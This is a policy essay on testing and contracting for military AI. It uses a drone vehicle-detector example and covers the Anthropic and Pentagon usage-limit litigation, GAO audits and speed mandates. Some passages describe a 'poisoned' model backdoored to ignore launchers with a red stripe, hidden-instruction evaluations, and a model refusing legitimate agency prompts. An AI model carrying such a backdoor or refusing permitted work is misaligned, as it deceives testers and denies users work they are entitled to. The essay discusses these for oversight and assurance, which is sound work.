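Secret training data can undermine even the performance row, which looks the safest. A test with no errors on 299 vehicles from a public image collection is nearly worthless if the vendor trained the detector on that collection. The buyer can't check this without the training data, so it has to film vehicles itself.

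One advantage of an air-gapped network is that the buyer knows when to test a model again, because somebody usually has to approve and transfer each new version. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers may be able to replace it without telling anyone.

### What a contract can secure

Data rights are the government's permissions to use, copy, change or share a company's data and software. They depend partly on who paid for the development, so the Pentagon automatically gets few rights to a model that a company built with its own money. It has to negotiate for any others, preferably while several companies are still competing for the contract.

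The drone contract could require the vendor to describe the training data and its known gaps, hand over its test results, give notice of every new version, and help investigators after an accident. It could also give the government ownership of the drone's footage and of the records of operators' decisions to dismiss marks. The George Mason paper proposes custom licences that give the Pentagon access for responsible AI purposes while protecting the company's property. Such a licence might let testers inspect training images at the vendor's office but not copy them or show them to a competitor.

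Maven shows how long it can take to learn to write specific contracts for AI. GAO reports that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly. Officials then couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They held a two-day meeting on data rights for legal, program and contract staff, and still wanted more training. Their later contracts had more specific terms on data ownership and better-defined AI requirements.

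FEMA officials could not share the damage model's output with state governments because they had not obtained the rights to do so when they awarded the contract. An air force with the same gap in its contract might be unable to send the drone's marks to an ally. On another project, FEMA saved time by using an existing contract, but then could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

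In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to cover government data, intellectual property and dependence on a single vendor in their AI contracts, and to use test data that the vendor cannot see. A drone contract could adopt most of these requirements. The Pentagon's own collection of standard clauses, which its 2022 plan had called for, was still under development in September 2025, so contract officers had to work out much of the wording themselves.

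Some of the Pentagon's largest AI purchases also bypass the usual contract rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed flexible agreements with four leading AI companies, worth up to $200 million each. These agreements attract companies that dislike government paperwork, but they don't always include the standard protections. GAO has warned that they can reduce accountability and transparency.

A contract cannot secure information the vendor doesn't have. A vendor that built its detector on another company's model may not know what data that model was trained on. Even an engineer with all the images and learned parameters may be unable to explain why the software marked a particular lorry.

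Classification and commercial secrecy can also combine to block a repair. Suppose testers find in Secret footage that the detector marks 13% of water tankers as launchers, but they are not allowed to tell the vendor's uncleared engineers. The engineers know that their training set contains only 11 tankers, but they treat that as a trade secret and won't tell the testers. The Pentagon could get clearances for two of the engineers, or film tankers on an open range and give the vendor the pictures.

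### Is cleared review weaker or stricter?

Critics of secrecy argue that people cannot hold the Pentagon to account for a system they are not allowed to know about. The history of face recognition supports them. Joy Buolamwini noticed its failures as a graduate student, without any agency appointing her to look. Someone in her position would never get access to a classified detector. Officials can also use classification to hide an embarrassing result, and a cleared reviewer who sees this happen may have no lawful way to tell the public.

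The opposite view is that cleared reviewers can examine a system in much more depth. A civilian auditor often has to work from what a company chooses to publish. A cleared tester can run the detector on real surveillance footage, watch operators use it and compare its marks with what units later found on the ground. If the contract provides for it, the tester can also examine the training data. GAO's auditors, for example, could choose projects from a list that outside researchers may not read.

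Depth of access and the number of auditors can partly make up for each other. Suppose one cleared team has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw. If twenty outside groups with much less access each have a 5% chance and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The cleared team does better if it gets more time, and much worse if its superiors want a quick approval. A public audit also lets other people check whether the auditors did their job.

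The claim that cleared review is stricter is therefore plausible but hard for outsiders to test. It is most convincing when the reviewers work outside the programme, have the raw data and can delay or stop the system. A programme manager's own cleared staff, filling in the toolkit on a Secret network, have the data but lack the independence and the power to delay or stop the system.

The Pentagon could make the claim easier to judge without revealing any weaknesses. For each type of system, it could state whether outside testers had examined it, whether they had the power to stop it, and how many of their recommendations remained open. The inspector general already publishes information about open recommendations on CDAO's management, and such information would be of very little use to an opposing launcher crew.

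## Who sets the limits when a military buys a commercial model?

The drone team might buy a commercial language model to write a short report on each vehicle the detector marks, for the operator to check and the commander to read. The company that made the model would already have decided what customers may use it for, trained it to refuse some requests, and tested it for the dangers the company worries about, probably without considering reports on rocket launchers.

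### What comes with the model

A usage policy is a list of uses that customers agree to avoid. Such policies are common among AI vendors, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's note for contractors. Makers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Before release, they run safety evaluations, for example to test whether the model helps people build weapons or obeys instructions hidden in a document. They publish the results in a system card, which is similar to a model card but longer.

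The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes limits on the use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on military networks. The facts are largely undisputed. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic let these customers use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

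The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The commercial version of Claude has a separate safeguard that checks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, but on Claude Gov it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. A company that cannot see how customers use its model will not learn about many of the model's failures unless the customers report them.

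Refusals can also be failures. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The drone team could measure the problem by requesting reports on 299 typical images. If the model wrote all of them, the team could be 95% confident that the model refuses fewer than 1% of such requests. The team should also test awkward cases, such as a launcher beside a clinic, because the model may refuse these more often and the commander especially needs those reports.

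| What the maker supplies | Its use in the drone's assurance case | What the team still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | A warning about uses the maker considers unsuitable | Whether the model is good at the permitted uses |
| Trained refusals | Little, until testers measure them | How often the model refuses a proper request |
| Safety evaluations | Some results may carry over, such as resistance to hidden instructions | Reports on real surveillance images |
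| System card | A list of known weaknesses to test first | Whether those weaknesses matter on this mission |

None of these supports a claim that the model describes launchers correctly. The Pentagon needs its own tests to support that claim. Before each new Claude model enters service, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations.

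### "Any lawful use"

In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, issued on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He barred models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful and required models to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, and also told it to make all the department's existing AI policy guidance match the strategy.

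Hegseth did not repeal the five principles of 2020, and the new paragraph does not mention them. The principles are commitments about how the Pentagon's own personnel will behave, while most of the paragraph is about what suppliers may build or demand. The paragraph also fits poorly with the "reliable" principle, which calls for explicit, well-defined uses. A program office can still define those uses itself, but under the new clause it can no longer rely on the supplier's contract to do so.

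A use can be lawful even if the model is bad at it. No law forbids asking the report-writing model to describe vehicles under snow, though it might get half of them wrong. The law also leaves many decisions to the Pentagon, since the main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a departmental policy.

Since June, NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that defines "reliable" and "steerable", has required that no vendor be able to disable or alter a fielded system without government approval. Testers have good reason to want this rule, because an unannounced change could invalidate their results. But the rule could also delay an urgent repair. If a vendor discovered that its model sometimes reports weapons that aren't there, it would need approval before replacing the version on the drone.

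NSPM-11 restricts what a supplier can do to a system, and the January clause restricts the conditions a supplier can put in a contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over both.

### How the dispute began

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. By then the Pentagon had authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified work and, after 18 months of vetting, given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Both prohibitions were in force throughout, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk.

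That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its three million personnel. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes surveillance possible in ways that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge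 cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael thought terms stricter than the law gave a company an "operational veto". In a later declaration, he said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's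 use in the operation.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

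Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors' other business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

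### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that might compromise its systems. On 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the designation under the older law, which it said nobody had applied to an American company before.

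The government's argument changed during the case. In a March filing, it argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its technology in wartime, as Frenkel (2026) reported for the New York Times. Anthropic responded with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it or shut it down. The government then focused on the risk that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version.

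Lin observed that many suppliers could do the same. If the Pentagon's tests can detect a poisoned model, they protect it against Anthropic too, and if they can't, it is also exposed to whichever company replaces Anthropic. The tests could realistically fail, since ordinary tests would miss a detector trained to ignore launchers with a red stripe. The government answered that it trusted the other suppliers but no longer trusted Anthropic. Trust matters when tests are weak, but it is hard to document as evidence.

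Lin also objected to how the Pentagon had assessed the risk. Its regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The four-page assessment did not discuss why testing each model before use would be insufficient. A reviewer of an assurance case would have objected to both Michael's authorship and this omission.

The final rulings came a month apart.

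| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone manipulating a product so as to deny its function, with or without a bad motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
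| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the second ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but considered them irrelevant under the 2018 law. The absence of a "kill switch" did not reassure the majority, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever. This reasoning could affect other AI companies, since most train their models to refuse some requests.

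Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate", which appears beside "sabotage" in the law, as meaning deliberate deception, and did not think it covered a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being called a threat.

One designation therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). It does not appear to have decided by early December. The government was expected to appeal the California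 ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Neither court decided who should set the limits on a military model. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The cases were about whether the Pentagon could do more than choose another supplier.

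### What the other suppliers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". His remark suggests that those suppliers had accepted "all lawful uses" or were willing to. It does not show which technical safeguards they kept, or what they told the Pentagon about their models' weaknesses.

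Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his memo is weak evidence about OpenAI's terms. But a technical layer has one advantage over a contractual prohibition, because testers can submit forbidden requests and count how many get through. A layer that blocked lawful requests would also restrict the Pentagon in practice, whatever the contract allowed.

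By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The replacements included models tuned for military use. Such tuning can make a model more useful to soldiers, but because it changes the model, the maker's published evaluations of the ordinary version are weaker evidence of how the tuned one behaves.

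According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company against the Pentagon. So did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

### A veto or an operating limit?

The Pentagon's case is about responsibility. Voters can remove a president, and a commander can face a court martial, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a company's chief executive. Writing for a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a serious practical problem, because a commander can't wait for a company to respond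 when a launcher is about to fire on a town. The terms may also be unclear. Under Pentagon policy, a drone sent to hit a particular tank formation is semi-autonomous, but a supplier might consider it "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic's case rests partly on what it knows about its models' errors. Suppose its engineers know that one in 200 of a model's reports describes a nonexistent weapon. With 38 marked vehicles a day, the drone's report-writing model would make this error about once every five days. If operators check each report against the image and catch 90% of these errors, one gets through about every 53 days. If engineers instead let the model choose targets and fire, nobody would catch any of these errors. The same error rate might therefore be tolerable in a decision aid but not in an autonomous weapon.

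The maker can supply the figure of one in 200 without knowing anything about war, but it is the commander's job to decide how many false reports are worth accepting to find a launcher. The figure might be much worse on infrared images, which the maker may never have tested, and the maker would not see errors made on a classified network.

Anthropic describes the prohibited uses as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". This closely resembles the out-of-scope section that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards, and engineers would recognise it as an operating limit, like the maximum speed in an aircraft's manual. An aircraft maker can support its limit with test results, but Lin's summary of the emails includes no error rates for autonomous warfare and no performance threshold for lifting the prohibition.

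Anthropic also gave ethical reasons, telling the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The prohibition on autonomous warfare looks mostly like an operating limit, since Anthropic based it on what Claude could do at the time. The prohibition on surveillance is closer to an ethical veto, because Amodei would still object that the law had not caught up even if a perfectly accurate model collected only what its user wanted.

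The prohibition on autonomous warfare was crude even as an operating limit. US Central Command reportedly used Claude to help generate about 1,000 targets in a day during the Iran campaign. This apparently did not count as autonomous warfare as long as people approved the targets, even if they barely reviewed them. A more useful limit would have specified how thoroughly people must check the model's output.

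Deleting a usage limit doesn't change the model, so existing test results remain valid. But the drone team loses a warning from the people who trained the model, and a boundary that applied unless someone negotiated an exception. The team would have to discover on its own that the model invents weapons in its reports. If the model does so in one report in 200, a test of 100 reports would miss the problem about 61% of the time (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61).

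The Pentagon could get the supplier's warnings without giving it a veto. A contract could allow any lawful use but require the supplier to list the uses it has tested, the failures it knows about and the uses it advises against. If a commander wanted to use the model in a way the supplier had not tested or had advised against, the Pentagon would first run its own tests, and a named official would accept the remaining risk in writing, as MIL-STD-882E already requires for other hazards.

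This approach would work only if suppliers were candid, and a company that has watched the Pentagon designate a competitor may leave some failures off its list. The approach also would not have resolved the disagreement over surveillance, because Anthropic objected partly to the state of the law, which only Congress can change.

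## Have the tools changed what American programmes do?

A supplier's warning or a self-assessment entry makes no difference until somebody acts on it. American programmes have had the toolkit since November 2023. A year later, the Department of Defense described it as a process that "identifies, tracks, and improves alignment of AI projects" with good practice and the five ethical principles, but there is little public evidence about whether it has improved that alignment.

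### What would count as influence

A toolkit has influenced a programme if somebody did something different because of it. On the drone project, that could take several forms.

| Change | On the drone | A record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A new requirement | The contract gains a limit on false marks for water tankers | A contract revision dated after the statement of concern |
| An altered design | Each operator's screen shows one drone's video instead of four | A change request that cites the concern |
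| An extra test | Testers film 30 tankers | A test plan that gives the toolkit answer as its reason |
| A delay or refusal | A commander holds the software back until engineers retrain it | A signed decision with reasons |

A delay would be stronger evidence that the tools had changed a programme than new contract wording, because somebody loses time and perhaps a promotion over a delay, while anyone can add a sentence to a contract. Numbers of downloads, trained staff or completed forms would show only that people used the toolkit.

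It is also hard to tell what caused a change. The testers might have filmed the tankers anyway because an operator complained. Comparing programmes with and without the toolkit would help. Suppose 30% of programmes without it add a test for danger to civilians, and 50% of those with it do. Researchers would need about 93 programmes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Pentagon knew of 378 uses of AI in February 2026, so it probably had enough projects to run such a comparison by giving the toolkit to some offices a year before others, but it does not appear to have tried.

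### Ten projects in the summer of 2025

GAO's report of 14 October 2026, written after the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review, is the closest thing to a survey of actual practice. GAO questioned ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Each answered questions about one AI project between 12 June and 14 August 2025. EconoTimes summarised the answers.

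| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

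These components found it easier to create committees than to change projects. Nine had at least started setting up an oversight body, but four had not identified any operational risks in the project they described. It is hard to believe that any military AI project has none, so those four had probably either not looked for risks or not recorded them.

The answers about requirements are more ambiguous. The tenets mostly concern how the department organises itself, so the drone team could have a strict limit on false marks in its contract and still answer that no requirement matched the tenets. A team could also have matching requirements that it wrote for other reasons.

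The three who didn't know about monitoring are the most worrying, because someone has to budget for it before a system enters service. How much this matters varies, but the ten projects included automatic target recognition, where an unnoticed decline in accuracy could kill people.

GAO cautions that the ten cases can't show how common these problems are across the department. Even if GAO had chosen the cases at random, a result of four in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74% for the share of all projects. The survey also predates the January 2026 strategy, so it can't show how the strategy affected practice.

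### The office behind the toolkit

Teams that wanted help during the survey would have had trouble finding it. The Responsible AI Working Council, which has brought the department's components together since May 2021, was the main forum for hearing about problems with the original toolkit, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including the generative AI version of the toolkit.

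Officials at four components said that while the council was not meeting, they ran into Responsible AI problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the department's 2022 implementation plan. The council has resumed its meetings but has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks the meetings could lapse again.

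CDAO is also short of staff. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but CDAO had filled only three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports this figure. The components do most of the work themselves, so three people need not review each of the 378 known uses of AI, but they could hardly keep up with what the teams were learning. Officials thought CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring.

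The restructuring came after the department demoted the office. The head of CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the department placed CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO.

CDAO's records from April 2026 listed 29 of the implementation plan's 64 lines of effort as unfinished, nearly four years after the Deputy Secretary signed the plan. One of the first the department completed was appointing a Responsible AI lead in each component, which was a sensible start but does not in itself change a system.

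GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council and address its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but GAO still lists them as open, and agreement may not mean quick action. In an earlier review, GAO asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. In the October report, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's older AI recommendations.

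### What buyers changed, and why

GAO's April 2026 review of 13 AI purchases, four of them at the Pentagon, provides better evidence of changed practice. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible for them.

According to GAO, Maven's officials were adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts. They also tested several vendors' products under small contracts before committing to larger purchases. A responsible AI tool should produce changes like these, but the officials said they had learned from Maven's vague early contracts. The project began three years before the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles, so no toolkit was available to help officials write those contracts.

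The review also includes two cases in which agencies decided against AI because of price or value for money. The Army rejected a proposal to use AI to improve targeting on its new XM-30 combat vehicle because licence fees would have been about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave up a program that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost.

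Officials at every agency in the review told GAO they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI. In the Pentagon's case, that is a poor sign for the toolkit, which had been public for nearly two years when GAO finished checking policies in September 2025. But the toolkit deals more with building and using a system than with negotiating a contract.

The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets had a better chance of changing programmes, because a contract could require them, but the unit was satisfied once a team had recorded the issues. No published account appears to name an American military system that was redesigned, delayed or dropped because of the worksheets or the toolkit.

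Such cases may still exist. Teams keep their own answers, many projects are secret, and a drone team that added a test for tankers would have no reason to announce it. But the Pentagon has good reason to publicise a success, and it could draw examples from unclassified projects in medicine and maintenance. Its silence is weak evidence that large effects are rare.

### Orders to move faster

Since January 2026, programme managers have had strong reasons to spend less time on assessment. In the AI strategy, Hegseth told CDAO to arrange with vendors to have their newest models in use within 30 days of public release. The instruction covers commercial models, such as the one that might write reports on marked vehicles, but does not directly cover a detector that a contractor builds specially for the drone.

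The Department of War also changed how it judges projects. CDAO measures how quickly seven "pace-setting projects" deploy AI and reports the results to the Deputy Secretary every month. It also ranks a longer list of projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. If the drone team spends three weeks investigating tankers, the next monthly report will show the delay but may never show the benefit, because nobody counts the false reports that the investigation kept from reaching a commander.

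Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with network authorisations, contracting and hiring rules. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters. Hegseth also said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", although "equitable" is still one of the five principles.

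The monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The toolkit has always been voluntary, so teams do not need a waiver to skip it. The board matters more for binding departmental rules, presumably including the manual on operational testing, because programmes can now ask to be excused from them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering set up and oversees the board, and now also supervises CDAO, which maintains the toolkit.

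The delay is easiest to see in authorisations. Courtney estimates that they take three to six months, so meeting the 30-day target would mean cutting that time by between two-thirds and five-sixths. Army devices in the field also need a separate assessment, because approval for an office network does not cover them. Much of this work concerns network security, and the Pentagon could shorten it without reducing the tests of whether a model describes launchers correctly, but Hegseth put both on the same list of blockers.

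Courtney also describes a detailed guide to buying AI that the Air Force developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Because the Air Force never made it an instruction, program offices don't have to follow it, and they have used it inconsistently.

### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which old models lose. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He thinks small teams should give operators AI, collect their reactions within days, and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Under this approach, field use is a kind of test, perhaps a more realistic one than a trial on a range. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

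The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that China is adopting AI faster while the Pentagon delays expanding its own use, sometimes because people worry about military AI. It says these people overlook the human oversight and accountability rules that already guard against catastrophe.

Delaying authorisation does harm. Suppose operators find 12 of the 20 military vehicles on their route each day without the software and 18 with it. Waiting 90 days for authorisation would mean missing 540 vehicles they could have found, and some of those would be launchers that went on to fire. If the supplier of the report-writing model releases a new version every three months and approval takes four months, the unit will never have the current version.

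But some checks take very little time. In the earlier example, there were 20 wrong marks a day, and the commander received one false report a day if operators accepted 5% of them and eight if they accepted 40%. Over 90 days, that adds up to 90 false reports or 720. Testers could watch operators deal with 59 wrong marks in about three days, and roughly 18 vehicles would not be found during that delay. The trial is well worth the delay, while a second security review of unchanged software may not be. Hegseth's strategy doesn't help a program manager distinguish between these two kinds of check.

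The argument from existing guardrails also has a weakness. It assumes programmes have the oversight that policy describes, but three of GAO's ten respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs.

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but they object that the Pentagon hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts quickly. On 1 May 2026 it raised the number of approved suppliers of advanced models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. The White House called for assurance in June's presidential memorandum but did not name an office to provide it or direct any funding to it. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model with unknown weaknesses and work around it.

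The Pentagon was supposed to hold initial demonstrations of the strategy's pace-setting projects by July, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it missed the date and has said nothing about their status. The delay suggests that testing rules were not the only thing slowing the projects down, since the board had the power to waive most of those rules, though it doesn't show that speed is a bad goal.

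### A smaller test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' testing and reports on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times (2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to POGO, a group that campaigns against waste and misconduct in government. An office with few AI specialists of its own would probably need such contractors. In August 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) cited a USNI News report that the test office's budget would fall by 80%.

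In a later review, GAO found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems. The cuts included many of the action officers who assess individual programmes. If the office oversaw the same number of systems before the order, the average per employee rose from about 1.8 to 3.8. These averages include employees who do only administrative work.

Former officials disagree about the consequences of the staff cuts. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), some said that the quality of second opinions might suffer but safety might not, since the services would still test their own weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, others acknowledged that weapons might reach units sooner but feared the loss of an "honest broker".

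For the drone, the service could still count false marks and run trials with operators, but it might lose the outsider who asks why testers planted false marks on family cars when the software's real mistakes involve tankers. The cut could even cause delays, because the director has to approve exceptions to the AI testing manual for programmes on the oversight list, and a smaller staff must either take longer over each request or examine it less closely.

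### Section 1533

Congress has ordered more formal assessment. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a cross-functional team to assess and oversee AI models. The team must write a department-wide framework that covers testing procedures, security requirements and, as Lawfare notes, "compliance with ethical principles".

The head of CDAO leads the team, which closes by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Pentagon must also name officials to lead particular uses of AI, assess its major AI systems by 2028 and brief Congress on the results.

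Courtney gives June 2026 as the deadline for creating the team, and AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for the framework. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the team by early December 2026, though it may have formed one without saying so.

The framework could have more influence than the toolkit because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. The department will have to assess its major systems whether or not their program managers volunteer. But Congress left the department to write the standards, so the framework could contain measurable limits or another set of questions. The department will also have at most about a year and a half between the framework's deadline and the deadline for assessing the major systems. The team's leader comes from an office that had filled three of its ten Responsible AI posts.

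Congress is interested in speed too. A House Armed Services subcommittee has drafted a provision titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" for the 2027 act. If it passes, the Pentagon could have one framework for assessing models and another for deploying them quickly. Program managers would then need to know which takes priority when a test is unfinished on the thirtieth day.

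## Have other militaries built assurance differently?

An American team building a vehicle detector for a drone does not have to use the RAI Toolkit, but a British team building the same detector would have to assess the detector's ethical risks and get approval, because the Ministry of Defence made both compulsory in November 2024. Australia began with a voluntary method and added a binding policy in March 2026. NATO has agreed on principles but leaves its members to apply them to their own systems.

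| | Civilian practice it draws on | Does it bind? | Who can refuse or stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon toolkit | NIST's framework, IEEE 7000 | No | Nobody, under the toolkit itself |
| British directive (2024) | Civil standards wherever they fit | Yes, for ministry staff | An approving official, whose seniority depends on the risk |
| Australian method (2020) | IEEE ethics guidance | Only if a contract includes it | Nobody, under the method itself |
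| Australian policy (2026) | The government's AI ethics principles | Yes, for defence personnel | Not stated, though a named officer must accept the risks |
| NATO principles (2021) | Product certification, still unfinished | As a commitment between governments | Each member, for its own systems |

### Britain: compulsory assessment

Britain's rules are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). In it, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice. The ministry called the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A team that can't meet a requirement may adapt it, but has to assess and manage the extra risk.

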